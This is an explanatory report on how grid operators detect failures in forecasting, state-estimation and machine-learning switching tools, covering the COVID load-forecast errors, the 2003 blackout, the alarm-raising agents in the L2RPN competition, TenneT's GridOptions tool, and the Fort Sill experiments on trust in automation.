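For a constant bias of δ megawatts and a daily standard deviation of σ, the typical wait for an alarm is about (3σ/δ)² days. If σ is 200 MW, a bias of 300 MW takes about four days to detect and a bias of 100 MW takes about 36. Halving σ cuts the wait to a quarter, so it is worth rerunning the model with measured temperatures before counting errors. The real wait would often be longer because errors on successive days tend to be correlated, as Obst and colleagues found in their standard model, and the limit has to be wider to avoid false alarms.

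### Teaching operators to read a run of errors

Operators can learn to notice a run of forecast errors without knowing its cause. A list of failure conditions covers only those someone has thought of, and in February 2020 nobody had listed a nationwide stay-at-home order. An instructor could give trainees the forecasts, loads and temperatures for March 2020 with the dates hidden, and ask on which day they would have told the forecasting desk that something had changed.

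The instructor would need to teach operators to check the size of errors as well as their direction. ISO New England aims for an even split, within five points, between forecasts that are too high and forecasts that are too low. In April 2020 the split was 66 to 34, but it had already been 61 to 39 in January, before the pandemic, so a lopsided month is weak evidence by itself. In May the split was back within the target, though the average error was still 2.49 percent. Perhaps the forecasters had corrected the bias by then, but demand was still harder to predict than usual.

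Trainees also need to know when to stop applying a correction. In May 2020, California's operator saw little or no reduction in the evening peak on warm days, though morning and midday load was still down. PJM expected something similar, because people working from home would run their air conditioning all day. An operator who had learned in April to take a few percent off every forecast would have scheduled too little generation for a hot evening. PJM's forecasters made a related mistake during Winter Storm Elliott, when they treated low load before the cold front as evidence about load the day after it.

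J.T. Smith, MISO's director of operations planning, told Tomich that MISO was over-forecasting as demand fell and feared under-forecasting as it recovered with reopening. Under-forecasting would be the more dangerous error. In Britain, where the May forecasts had been good, the operator said that demand was often harder to forecast than normal throughout August, and attributed this to the weather and the pandemic (Current±'s *The impact of the unprecedented COVID-19 period on forecasting*).

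### Rooftop solar and data centres

Slower changes can cause the same failure. Rooftop panels cut the load that the grid operator sees, so as more households install them, load at noon on a sunny day falls below its level in the training data. In 2018, California's grid operator was already examining how rooftop solar affected its forecast errors (Motley, 2018, *Briefing on day-ahead load forecasting*). In its 2020 analysis, ISO New England attributed the day-to-day volatility of load to both rooftop solar and COVID-19.

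The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is thinner. Campbell's warning that load growth has made MISO's traditional forecasting unsustainable gives reason to expect changed relationships, but it doesn't measure one. PJM's error for hourly peak loads was only 1.17 percent in November 2025, and in a winter storm in late January 2026 it forecast too much load, according to RTO Insider's *load forecast error*. Neither fact shows that data centres are making PJM's forecasts less accurate, and a storm can cause forecast errors in many other ways.

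A low system-wide error doesn't rule out the problem either. On a load of 100,000 MW, an error of 1.17 percent is 1,170 MW. With that as a rough stand-in for σ, a new 300 MW data centre missing from the forecast would take more than four months to show up in the running error. In a district where the usual error is 50 MW, it would show up on the first day, so operators should track errors by district where they can.

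## Missing and stale data: the state estimator and the 2003 blackout

During the 2020 lockdowns, the inputs to load forecasts were accurate but no longer related to demand as they had before. Inputs can also be wrong, because a sensor fails, a data link drops or a reading stops changing. Control rooms have decades of experience with this problem from the state estimator, which calculates the grid's current condition. Its equations come from physics rather than past data, so it is not a machine-learning tool. When its inputs are bad, it gives visible signs that operators learn to read, whereas a machine-learning forecast often gives none.

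### How a state estimator works

Sensors in substations measure voltages and power flows and report whether each circuit breaker (a large switch) is open or closed. A data-gathering system called SCADA sends these readings to the control room, often every few seconds. Most control centres still have no direct measurements from some of the equipment they need to watch, according to *How and Why the Blackout Began*, part of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's interim report on the 2003 blackout. Some of the readings that do arrive are wrong.

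The estimator fills the gaps by combining the readings with a model of the network. It typically uses a method called weighted least squares, according to NERC's *Real-time Assessment Quality of Analysis* (2019), a guide for grid companies. The program searches for the state x, meaning the size and phase angle of the voltage at every busbar, that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ ((zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ)²

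Here zᵢ is a meter's reading, hᵢ(x) is what that meter would read if the grid were in state x, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error, so accurate meters count for more. The reading's residual is zᵢ − hᵢ(x) at the best x.

Suppose line A brings power into a substation and lines B and C carry it away. The true flows are 600 MW in on A and 300 MW out on each of the others, but the meter on C froze an hour ago at 200 MW. The three readings can't all be right, because the power entering must equal the power leaving. If the meters are equally accurate, the best fit spreads the 100 MW discrepancy evenly, leaving a residual of about 33 MW on each reading. An operator can tell that something is wrong at this substation, but not which meter is faulty.

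With another meter at the far end of line C, correctly reading 300 MW, the best fit becomes 320 MW on B and 260 MW on C. The residuals are 20 MW for the meters on A and B, 40 MW for the new meter and 60 MW for the frozen one. The largest residual is now at the faulty meter, and if the software drops that reading, the other three agree exactly. This works because there are four readings for only two unknown flows.

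The equations for a real network are nonlinear, so the program starts from a guess and improves it in repeated steps. It converges when the steps become negligibly small. If the readings are too inconsistent with the model, the program may never converge, or it may converge on a solution with a large mismatch, in which the power entering and leaving some busbar does not balance. One common cause is a wrong topology, such as a model that still includes a line that has tripped. A failure to converge therefore probably means the data or the model is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the grid itself is in danger.

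Losing the estimator also disables contingency analysis, a program that starts from the estimator's solution and simulates losing each line or generator, one at a time. Operators can still see the raw readings, but they can't easily see which single failure would overload the remaining lines.

### MISO's estimator on August 14, 2003

The blackout of August 14, 2003 affected about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. It began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the transmission lines. MISO was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, the organisation that monitors the grid across a wide area and warns the companies in it of problems.

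At about 12:15, MISO's estimator produced a solution with a high mismatch, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). A 230-kV line in the region was out of service, but the model still listed it as in service because no one had yet set up the automatic link for its status. To find the fault, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. He corrected the line's status and got a good solution at 13:00, but he forgot to switch the trigger back on before he went to lunch.

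Someone noticed at about 14:40 and turned the trigger back on, but the estimator still failed to solve. By then another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had tripped after touching a tree. It lay in PJM's area, and its status wasn't automatically linked to MISO's model either. At 15:09 a MISO engineer suggested that this line was the problem, but an operator mistakenly replied that it was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to solve the model with the line shown as in service, until the operator called PJM. The estimator solved once MISO had corrected the status, and it was back in full automatic operation by 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade of failures began.

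The mismatch correctly indicated that the model differed from the grid. The delay came from one person's belief about a line's status, which a phone call could have checked at 15:09. Operators can learn from this to treat a failure to converge as a reason to question line statuses, including those they feel sure of.

The loss of the Stuart–Atlanta line had almost no electrical effect on FirstEnergy's lines, and the task force concluded that it mattered only because it disabled the estimator. It is less clear what a working estimator would have changed. MISO considered the tool still under development at the time. According to a list in the task force's report, MISO's contingency analysis also showed several hundred violations at around 15:00, some of them on FirstEnergy's system. This is hard to reconcile with the timeline, in which MISO was without the tool that afternoon. If MISO's staff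 did have that list, they could easily have missed a few important warnings in it.

### FirstEnergy's alarms

FirstEnergy's failure was more serious because its operators didn't know about it. They relied on audible and on-screen alarms to notice changes among thousands of readings, and the company's system had nothing to warn them if those alarms failed. The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm software then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up until its buffers overflowed.

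At 14:41 the server running the stalled alarm software failed, and a backup took over all its programs. The backup failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Paper strip charts kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines at the last valid measurement. The task force found no indication that any operator noticed the charts.

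Automatic pages alerted FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every program running, but the alarm software was still frozen. The staff did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving, and the operators did not know there was a problem. An operator first told the computer staff about it at 15:42. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), more than 90 minutes passed before operators began to suspect the alarms.

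Meanwhile three of FirstEnergy's 345-kV lines touched overgrown trees and tripped, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. All three were carrying power within their emergency ratings. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, by around 15:46 the only way to avert the blackout might have been to cut off at least 1,500 to 2,500 MW of load around Cleveland, and even that may have been too late.

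At 14:32 the neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called FirstEnergy's operators to say that a line the two companies shared had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's screens showed no alarm, so the operator dismissed the call. Most of the measurements were still arriving correctly, and the operators could have checked them by hand if they had known they needed to. They took the absence of alarms as evidence that the grid was fine, but a long silence on a hot afternoon, along with phone calls about lines tripping, should have prompted them to test the alarms.

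### What TOP-010 requires

NERC's standard on these tools is TOP-010. Its 2019 guide explains version TOP-010-1(i), titled *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*. That version applies to transmission operators, which run the high-voltage lines, and to balancing authorities, which match generation to load. A companion standard, IRO-018-1(i), sets corresponding rules on the quality of analysis for reliability coordinators.

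The first requirement is about data. A transmission operator must have a procedure that addresses the quality of the real-time data it uses. The third is about analysis, meaning the assessments of present and possible conditions that companies had to make at least every 30 minutes under the standards in force in 2019. For these the company's procedure must include:

- criteria for evaluating the quality of the analysis
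- a way to indicate that quality
- actions to take when the quality is poor

The standard doesn't set the criteria, but for a state estimator, NERC suggests monitoring the number of steps to a solution, the time since the last solution, the mismatch at each busbar, implausible voltages, and how recently the input data was refreshed. A company that switches to a backup tool needs criteria for that tool too.

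Companies must show operators the quality of the real-time data, but they may send indications of analysis quality to support staff instead because, according to the guidance, other staff sometimes monitor the analysis. This can work well when the support staff call the control room promptly, but roughly the same arrangement failed at FirstEnergy, where the computer staff got the automatic pages and the operators heard nothing. A company can close this gap by sending the same alert to both groups. NERC's published rationale for the standard includes an audible or visual alert for degraded monitoring or analysis among the things that real-time monitoring may involve.

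The third requirement covers assessments of the grid's real-time condition, not forecasts of this evening's wind. A forecasting team could still use the three-part procedure.

### Losing these tools since 2003

Failures of control-room software remain common. NERC's working group on energy management systems, the software suites that include SCADA and the estimator, analysed 521 failures that companies reported between October 2013 and April 2019 (NERC, 2021). That is nearly eight a month, and the true number is probably higher because reporting was voluntary.

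The case closest to a frozen forecast input appears in NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide*, in a lesson from April 2022. After a company installed a new model of its network, a software fault let its state estimator keep solving with power-flow data that had stopped updating. Residuals may not reveal this fault. If one meter freezes, its readings become inconsistent with those of its neighbours as soon as conditions change. If every meter freezes at the same moment, the readings remain consistent because they describe a real but past condition of the grid, and the estimator returns a solution that fits them. The company responded with a vendor's workaround, a better test environment, and alerts for continuous measurements that do not update for 15 minutes and on-off signals that do not update for an hour (PJM (2022)).

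Other lessons concern what operators do when a tool stops working. NERC's *Importance of State Estimator Save Cases and Troubleshooting Guide* (2015) describes an incident in which a company's state estimator failed to solve for 37 minutes. Operators could still see and control the grid, and they confirmed that their reliability coordinator's own estimator was working. The company never found the cause because it had not been saving the estimator's cases. It wrote a troubleshooting guide for operators, gave them refresher training and began saving cases more often. NERC recommended that this training include recent cases in which the estimator had failed.

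NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) describes another company that lost its estimator. The company asked its reliability coordinator to watch for dangerous contingencies and used a simpler backup calculation for its own assessments. Both companies could respond quickly because they knew the tool was down.

NERC's *Back Office EMS Support Tools Impact Real-Time Situational Awareness* (2018) describes a company where someone running a back-office study opened and changed a control display, which disabled half of the contingency lists in the live system. The operators found out only when their reliability coordinator called about a contingency that should have been on their screens. A tool with half its cases missing still produces a list of results, and the shorter list of problems can make the grid look more secure than it is.

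### What a forecast does with a missing input

The inputs to a machine-learning forecast don't have to satisfy any equation, and there is no convergence step that could fail, so a bad input may go unnoticed until the actual load or wind output is known.

A neural network cannot compute a forecast if an input is missing, so engineers write code that substitutes a value. The code may repeat the last reading, use the average from the training data, or estimate the value from nearby stations. Some tree-based models accept a blank and send it down a default branch. All these methods keep the forecast running, and on a mild day with many other inputs, the loss of accuracy may be tiny. But the screen may look the same whether the input was real or not.

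Substitution also tends to fail when the forecast matters most. For example, an ice storm can knock out the weather station that measures the cold. Suppose a utility's load rises by 100 MW for every degree the temperature drops, the true temperature is −12 °C, and the software substitutes the winter average of 0 °C. The load forecast will be 1,200 MW too low. An input check that runs after the substitution won't catch the error, because 0 °C is a typical value in the training data.

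A frozen sensor is harder to catch than a missing one, because software that looks for blanks finds none. In an invented example, a 600 MW wind farm has one wind sensor, and a tool forecasts the farm's output an hour ahead from the current wind speed. Between 3 and 12 metres per second, the tool's fitted curve for wind speed v is

output = 600 × (v³ − 27) / 1,701 MW

To keep the arithmetic simple, the wind measured at the start of each hour stays constant for that hour. At 14:00 the wind is 10 m/s. A fault then freezes the reading while the wind dies down.

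| Hour starting | True wind (m/s) | Sensor reading (m/s) | Forecast (MW) | Actual output (MW) | Error (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 10 | 10 | 343 | 343 | 0 |
| 15:00 | 9 | 10 | 343 | 248 | +95 |
| 16:00 | 8 | 10 | 343 | 171 | +172 |
| 17:00 | 7 | 10 | 343 | 111 | +232 |
| 18:00 | 6 | 10 | 343 | 67 | +276 |

A reading of 10 m/s is well within the normal range, so it passes a range check all afternoon. By 18:00, when load is often near its peak, the operator is counting on 276 MW that does not exist. If the software had detected the fault and substituted a historical average of 7.5 m/s, the forecast would have looked just as normal, but it would have been 139 MW every hour, about 200 MW too low at 14:00 and about 70 MW too high at 18:00.

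An operator who knows the farm's measured output can compare it with the output the wind sensor implies, which gives something like a residual. At 16:00 the sensor indicates wind strong enough for 343 MW, but the turbines are producing 171 MW. Either the sensor is wrong or half the turbines have stopped, and a call to the farm would show which. The operator could also compare the reading with a neighbouring farm's. Checking for repeated values would be quicker still. If the sensor reports to one decimal place every ten minutes and a steady wind repeats the previous value about one time in ten, six repeats in a row would happen by chance about once in a million. Checking only that new messages arrive may not be enough, because a faulty sensor can keep sending an old value with a new time stamp.

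Software should do most of this checking, since an operator can't watch every sensor. The operator still needs to see the result, so the forecast display could show the age of the oldest important input and mark any forecast that uses a substituted value. Instructors could then freeze one input during a simulated shift and record how long trainees take to notice, with and without the mark.

Real forecasts suffer from bad feeds. MISO's software switches wind forecast vendors when forecasts are missing or poor, so the error it has avoided can't be used to measure how often a feed alone is to blame. Bad data can also disrupt generator control. A September 2023 lesson in NERC's guide describes how, after a routine quarterly model update, an error in translating the model led a company's automatic control software to send invalid instructions to its generators.

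Operators who lost a state estimator could fall back on raw readings, a backup calculation or another control room. If a forecast fails, the fallback might be a second vendor, a list of similar past days, or yesterday's load corrected by hand, and operators need to have practised using it beforehand. In its white paper on machine learning in control rooms, NERC asks operators whether they could manage if the tool failed now.

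## Unusual topologies: grid assistants that warn when they are unsure

MISO's state estimator failed in August 2003 because its model of the grid was wrong. A machine-learning tool that advises on switching can fail even when its model of the grid is correct, if the topology is unlike those in its training data. Such a topology can arise after several outages, or when operators have switched a substation into an unusual arrangement. Some researchers have tried to solve this problem by building tools that warn the operator when the tool's advice is likely to fail.

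### Why a fitted rule breaks when lines are missing

The power a line carries depends on which other lines are in service. Suppose four identical lines carry 1,200 MW into a city, so each carries 300 MW. With one line out, the other three carry 400 MW each. Engineers fit a tool to records of the full network and every single-line outage, and the resulting rule is that each missing line adds 100 MW to each remaining line. This rule matches every record exactly.

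Then a storm takes out two lines. The rule gives 500 MW on each remaining line, but the true flow is 600 MW, because two lines now carry all 1,200 MW. If each line can safely carry 550 MW, the tool shows the grid as secure even though both lines are overloaded. The second outage adds twice as much flow to each remaining line as the first, and records of single outages don't show this.

Even with every line in service, switching inside a substation can change the flows just as much. A large substation often has two busbars joined by a switch called a coupler. When the coupler is open, the substation behaves as two separate points, and each line, generator and load connects to one or the other. Operators do this to steer power away from an overloaded line, which is cheap compared with paying power stations to change their output.

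A power grid has too many possible arrangements for engineers to simulate them all. A single substation in a standard test grid can have 65,000 configurations, as Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2025) note in *PFΔ*. For a larger test grid, *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) gives a theoretical upper limit of 2⁵³², or about 10¹⁶⁰. Many of those arrangements would be useless or dangerous, but even the plausible ones are too many to simulate. That grid has 186 lines, so there are 17,205 ways to lose two and more than a million ways to lose three, and each has to be combined with different levels of load, wind and sun. The tool's advice for arrangements outside the simulated sample depends on how well its fitted rule carries over to them.

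### Tests on unfamiliar networks

De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, measured how well such rules carry over to unfamiliar networks, using a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. They trained neural networks to imitate a slow program that simulates many switching actions and picks the one that leaves the most heavily loaded line with the most room. The training data had about 196,000 examples from the full network and from six versions of it with one line missing. The test on unfamiliar networks used about 12,700 examples from two further versions, each missing a line that had been in service in all the training data.

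The researchers compared three designs. One was a fully connected neural network, which takes all the measurements as one long list. The other two were graph neural networks, which pass information along the grid's connections. One of these received only the connections that existed at the time, while the other also received those that a switching action could make.

On familiar grid networks, the second graph design performed best, followed by the fully connected neural network and then the first, simpler graph design. On unfamiliar grid networks, both graph designs generalised better than the fully connected one. A grid company that tested only on familiar grid networks would have ranked the fully connected design above the first graph design and missed that it generalised worse.

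The test was mild, since each unfamiliar network was missing only one line. The training data also had no examples from days when the imitated program failed to keep the grid running, though leaving them out is reasonable when the aim is to copy good decisions.

Rivera and colleagues built a larger test for a related kind of tool, which estimates the flow on every line. Grid companies want these tools because checking every possible outage means solving thousands of flow problems, perhaps every five minutes, and exact methods are too slow. The test set contains 859,800 solved cases on six grids of 14 to 2,000 busbars, with up to two lines or generators out of service. Some cases are at the limit of the load a grid can carry.

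Rivera and colleagues point out that the developers of one earlier tool tested it on a model of the French grid with 6,470 nodes but never with a line missing. Another handles single outages on grids of up to 10,000 nodes, but its training data had little variety in load. An operator who hears that a tool is accurate on a national grid should therefore ask how many lines were out in the tests.

Their measure of error is also useful in a control room. It is the same kind of mismatch that a state estimator can show, calculated at each busbar:

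mismatch = √(Δp² + Δq²)

Here Δp is the imbalance in active power, which does useful work, and Δq is the imbalance in reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing any. In the storm example, the tool's two flows of 500 MW add up to 1,000 MW, but 1,200 MW is going into the city, so the 200 MW gap immediately reveals the error. A small mismatch is weaker evidence that the tool is right, because a flow problem can have several balanced solutions, some of them unusable in practice.

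A switching recommendation cannot be checked for balance violations, but software can simulate the action before showing it to the operator. Entrants in the competition described next could run such simulations, but they still failed to foresee many collapses.

### The competition that required an alarm

RTE, the French transmission grid operator, helped organise a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Entrants submit agents, programs that choose actions on a simulated grid. The 2021 edition attracted 100 participants and added a requirement that agents warn a human operator before failing. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes its design and results.

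The grid was about a third of a standard 118-busbar test network, with renewables supplying up to 20 percent of its energy. Each agent ran the grid for 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps. The agent could switch lines, rearrange substations and change generators' output, with more than 70,000 switching actions to choose from. A line that stayed overloaded for too long (15 minutes, for example) disconnected automatically, and its power shifted to the other lines. An "opponent" program also disconnected one of ten lines about once a day, for two to eight hours. A week ended in failure as soon as any customer lost supply.

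The agent could raise an alarm at any step and had to name one of three areas of the grid where it expected trouble. To prevent constant alarms, the organisers represented the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm used one point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent that had used all its points had to wait 16 hours before it could raise another alarm.

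The organisers judged 35 minutes to be the ideal warning, because an operator needs time to study the problem. An alarm counted only if it came more than 10 minutes and less than an hour before the collapse. For an alarm m minutes ahead, the reported scores fit this formula:

score = 100 × (1 − ((35 − m) / 25)²) × F

F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but its results match the squared version.) An alarm raised 20 minutes before a collapse earned 64 points if it named the right area and about 43 if it did not. A week without a collapse earned 100 points, and a collapse without a valid alarm lost 200. The alarm score made up 30 percent of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

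The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. These were their records in the other eight:

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Collapses with a valid alarm | 5 | 4 |
| Collapses with an alarm only 10 minutes ahead | 3 | 3 |
| Collapses with an alarm 75 minutes ahead | 0 | 1 |
| Valid alarms that named the right area | 1 | 0 |
| Average alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |

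The first row shows the failure rates that Marot and colleagues report as predicted, 63 and 50 percent. The row on areas follows from the scores. For example, an alarm 40 minutes ahead would have earned 96 points for the right area, but both agents received 64 for one, so they had named the wrong area. Together, the two agents were right once in nine times, while picking one of the three areas at random would have been right about three times.

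Most alarms did not precede a collapse. The winning agent ran the grid for about 130 days and raised 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 in total, but only five of its collapses came with a valid alarm. Some of the other alarms may have marked real dangers that the agent then escaped, but an operator would still have dropped other work dozens of times when no collapse followed.

It is also doubtful that 35 minutes is enough. In Germany, adjusting the topology by hand typically takes about 45 minutes during one stage of planning, and Belgian operators try to find a solution in under 30, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026). Of the nine valid alarms, six came at least 30 minutes ahead, and only two came at least 45 minutes ahead. No human took part, and the operator was represented only by the budget, so nobody tested whether a person could have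 saved the grid in that time.

### Why the better agents were harder to predict

The winning agent raised an alarm only if its search found no sequence of actions that would remove an existing overload. It searched up to four actions ahead, using a neural network to estimate how each action would change the flows and a simulator to check the best sequences. The runner-up combined fixed rules with a fitted model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be at that moment.

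An agent can create the unusual topology in which it then fails. In one January week, the runner-up raised the last alarm its budget allowed 75 minutes before the collapse, too early to count. It then made a long series of switching actions that took the grid far from its normal topology. Marot and colleagues describe it as apparently not knowing what it was doing.

The organisers also tested a simple rule with two less sophisticated agents: raise an alarm whenever one line was out and another was overloaded. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 month-long runs with an agent that took no action, but in only 10 with an agent that simulated many actions and chose the best. They then added a simulation of losing each line that the opponent could attack, which raised the counts to 21 and 13.

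An unmanaged grid fails for obvious reasons, so a simple rule can predict the failure. A capable agent fixes the obvious problems itself, so its remaining failures are the complicated ones. This is a reason to expect warnings to become harder to produce as assistants improve, though evidence from two agents on one small grid can't establish it. Marot and colleagues suggest that a fitted alarm model might do better than rules, but it would face the same difficulty with topologies outside its own training data.

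### GridOptions at TenneT

TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, has taken a different approach. Its tool, GridOptions, shows the operator several plans and the case for and against each. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe the first version in *GridOptions Tool*. It covered part of the 110 kV grid with nine substations that operators can reconfigure. Each evening, staff use forecasts to check whether any line will be overloaded the next day, and the tool suggests switching plans to relieve any overload.

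GridOptions calculates the flows for every arrangement within its limits, which allow at most three open couplers. It uses simplified flow equations to do this quickly enough. It then searches for sequences of arrangements that suit the whole day and narrows them to about 20 to 30 plans that differ from one another. A standard engineering program recalculates those plans with the full equations, including cases where any one element is lost.

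The operator sees a table with a row for each plan and a column for each hour. It shows the heaviest line loading in each hour, both with everything in service and after the worst single loss, along with the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. One plan may remove an overload at 8:00 but require switching two substations that morning, while another leaves the grid in its normal state and accepts the overload. Simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent.

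This version calculates flows from physics and finds plans by search, so it is not a machine-learning tool and avoids the two-outage error in the storm example. Viebahn and colleagues list machine learning as a possible way to speed it up. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) already applies reinforcement learning, which improves a rule by trial and error in simulation, to objectives from TenneT. A version sped up with machine learning may make the two-outage error.

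GridOptions has other limits that its operators can learn. Its plans depend on next-day forecasts, which its makers say are usually flawed. The first version also did not use the phase-angle difference across an open coupler as a criterion. A large difference can prevent operators from closing the coupler, so a plan could look good in the table but be impossible to carry out.

Operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan before using it, so a new set of plans every day would also have been too much to absorb. TenneT therefore first deployed the tool with a fixed shortlist, which it meant to update about once a month after going through new plans with the operators. This lets operators learn the plans before their shifts and avoids showing them unfamiliar topologies. However, the best plan for an unusual day may not be on the list. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective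 Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) describes a later planning method from TenneT and the software company Artelys that minimises the number of switching actions, among other things.

There is little evidence on how operators use GridOptions. For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Koster (2025) watched eight operators in a TenneT control room over two half-shifts and spoke with four of them. They compared the tool's plans with their own judgement. Koster describes the tool as early in its development.

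Koster also followed one operator through an overload that no forecast had shown. The loading on one connection rose to 120 percent. The operator simulated two ways of rerouting the power, found that neither was enough, and isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but left no protection against a further failure. The overload happened because a producer that had declared an output of 0 MW was generating 70 MW, so a plan made from the forecast the evening before could not have allowed for it.

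Other grid companies are at a similar stage. NESO, which runs Britain's electricity system, found that trials of topology tools were promising but still confined to test environments or limited control-room support.

### What AI4REALNET says is missing

AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, with RTE and TenneT among its partners. Its framework paper, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), examines GridOptions as its power grid example. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that evidence for and against several options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, because the operator has to weigh the options instead of accepting or rejecting a single answer. They offer no measurements from TenneT's operators to support this.

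The paper also notes that GridOptions does not show how uncertain its results are, that nobody has yet quantified its reliability or robustness, and that it does little to help operators learn or develop appropriate trust. The paper's two suggested additions are still proposals. One would let operators enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's, and the other would alert them when the tool recommends an action they have not seen before.

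The alert would be easy to build, since software can compare each plan with a list of past ones. A similar check for a machine-learning tool could compare the current topology with those in its training data. But there are so many possible topologies that an exact comparison would flag almost every day with a few outages, and operators would soon ignore the alerts. A useful alert needs a coarser measure, such as the number of lines out near the recommended action, and engineers would have to test whether the tool's errors rise with that number.

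### When no alarm comes

The competition gives a rough idea of how much a tool's own warnings can help. If an operator had responded to every valid alarm and saved the grid every time, the winner would have had collapses in three of the 24 weeks instead of eight, and the runner-up in four instead of eight. That is a large benefit, but even this generous estimate leaves a blackout in at least one week in eight.

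Teaching operators when the agents tend to fail could reduce the number of collapses that happen without a valid alarm. Marot and colleagues studied the agents' failures afterwards and found that, in these collapses, the opponent had often just cut a high-voltage line. Operators can see this from the desk, and one who knew about the pattern could take over as soon as such a line tripped, without waiting for an alarm that might come 10 minutes before the collapse.

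Some errors produce no alarm. In the example of the four lines, suppose two lines are out but the status of one has not reached the tool's model. The tool calculates 400 MW on each of three lines, when two lines are actually carrying 600 MW each. The calculated flows add up to 1,200 MW, so the mismatch is zero, and every simulated switching action starts from the same mistake and appears to confirm the plan. A better confidence estimate would not help, because the calculation is correct for the grid in the model. An operator could catch the error by comparing the tool's 400 MW with the meter on one of the lines.

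Standards in other industries call for a system to detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for and switch to a safe fallback. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) cite one such standard for road vehicles, but find that power systems and three other fields all lack safety guarantees for conditions unlike those in the training data.

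Alarms can also weaken the operator's own checking. Marot and colleagues warn that people supervising a reliable system may stop following it closely, and may not know what or where the problem is when they have to step in. An operator who relies on the alarm would be least prepared in the weeks when it comes late.

A tool's warnings can therefore reduce how much an operator has to watch for, but they can't replace training on its limits. The operator still needs to know how many simultaneous outages the developers tested, which substations the tool covers, and where its line statuses come from. A later section describes relevant experiments on teaching people where a model is weak. In a simulator, an instructor could leave one tripped line marked as in service, let the assistant recommend a plan without a warning, and record whether the trainee checks a meter before switching.

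## Explaining why an aid errs: the Fort Sill experiments

A switching assistant cannot warn of every failure, so operators have to learn its weaknesses beforehand. An instructor would naturally explain why a tool errs, for example that a load forecast misses in record cold because engineers fitted it to milder winters. Around 2000, researchers working with the US Army tested the effect of such explanations in experiments unrelated to power grids. Participants trusted an aid more and relied on it more once they knew why it might err, even when that trust was unwarranted.

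### The task and the aid

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of Fort Sill, a nearby Army post. Each student saw about 200 slides, each for about three-quarters of a second. About half contained one soldier, sometimes in plain view and sometimes well hidden, and the rest showed only terrain. After each slide, students had unlimited time to answer "present" or "absent" and rate their confidence on a five-point scale. The researchers told them that missing a soldier and reporting one who wasn't there were equally serious mistakes.

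The researchers told students that the aid, a "contrast detector", scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a person, then showed the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. In one study they randomly assigned students to an aid that was right 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time, and told them early on how reliable it was.

### What the explanation changed

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with this kind of task. Students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it err, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

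A contrast detector's errors are easy to explain, because a tree trunk or a patch of shade can stand out from its background much as a person does. Perhaps students who know this see a false "present" as a limit of a sensible method, while others conclude that the machine is broken. This explanation is a guess.

The result is mixed for anyone who trains operators. Explaining why an aid errs seems to reduce distrust of reliable aids. That distrust is a real problem, as with the operator who adds 3,000 MW to every forecast after one bad day. But the same explanation also raised students' trust in aids they would have done better to ignore.

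The evidence on trust is self-reported. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explaining AI systems to their users, the students rated their trust and reliance before and after the test trials. Dzindolet and colleagues themselves called for more valid and reliable questionnaires, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

### Errors when the aid is wrong and when it is right

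Researchers on automation call over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". To measure both in the same experiment, the team compared two probabilities:

over-reliance = P(student errs | aid is wrong)

under-reliance = P(student errs | aid is right)

In the study with three levels of reliability, over-reliance was 0.27 and under-reliance was 0.13. Over-reliance was higher at every level (p < .01). *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* reports that the study used 91 students and 226 slides. Some students worked without the aid, and the reported statistics imply that about 68 had it, or roughly 23 at each level of reliability.

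The researchers calculated the two error rates from students' answers and confidence ratings together, using signal detection theory, so the rates are not simple percentages of wrong answers. Each rate is the chance that, given one random slide with a soldier and one without, a student's ratings would point more strongly to a soldier in the empty slide. Blind guessing would score 0.5.

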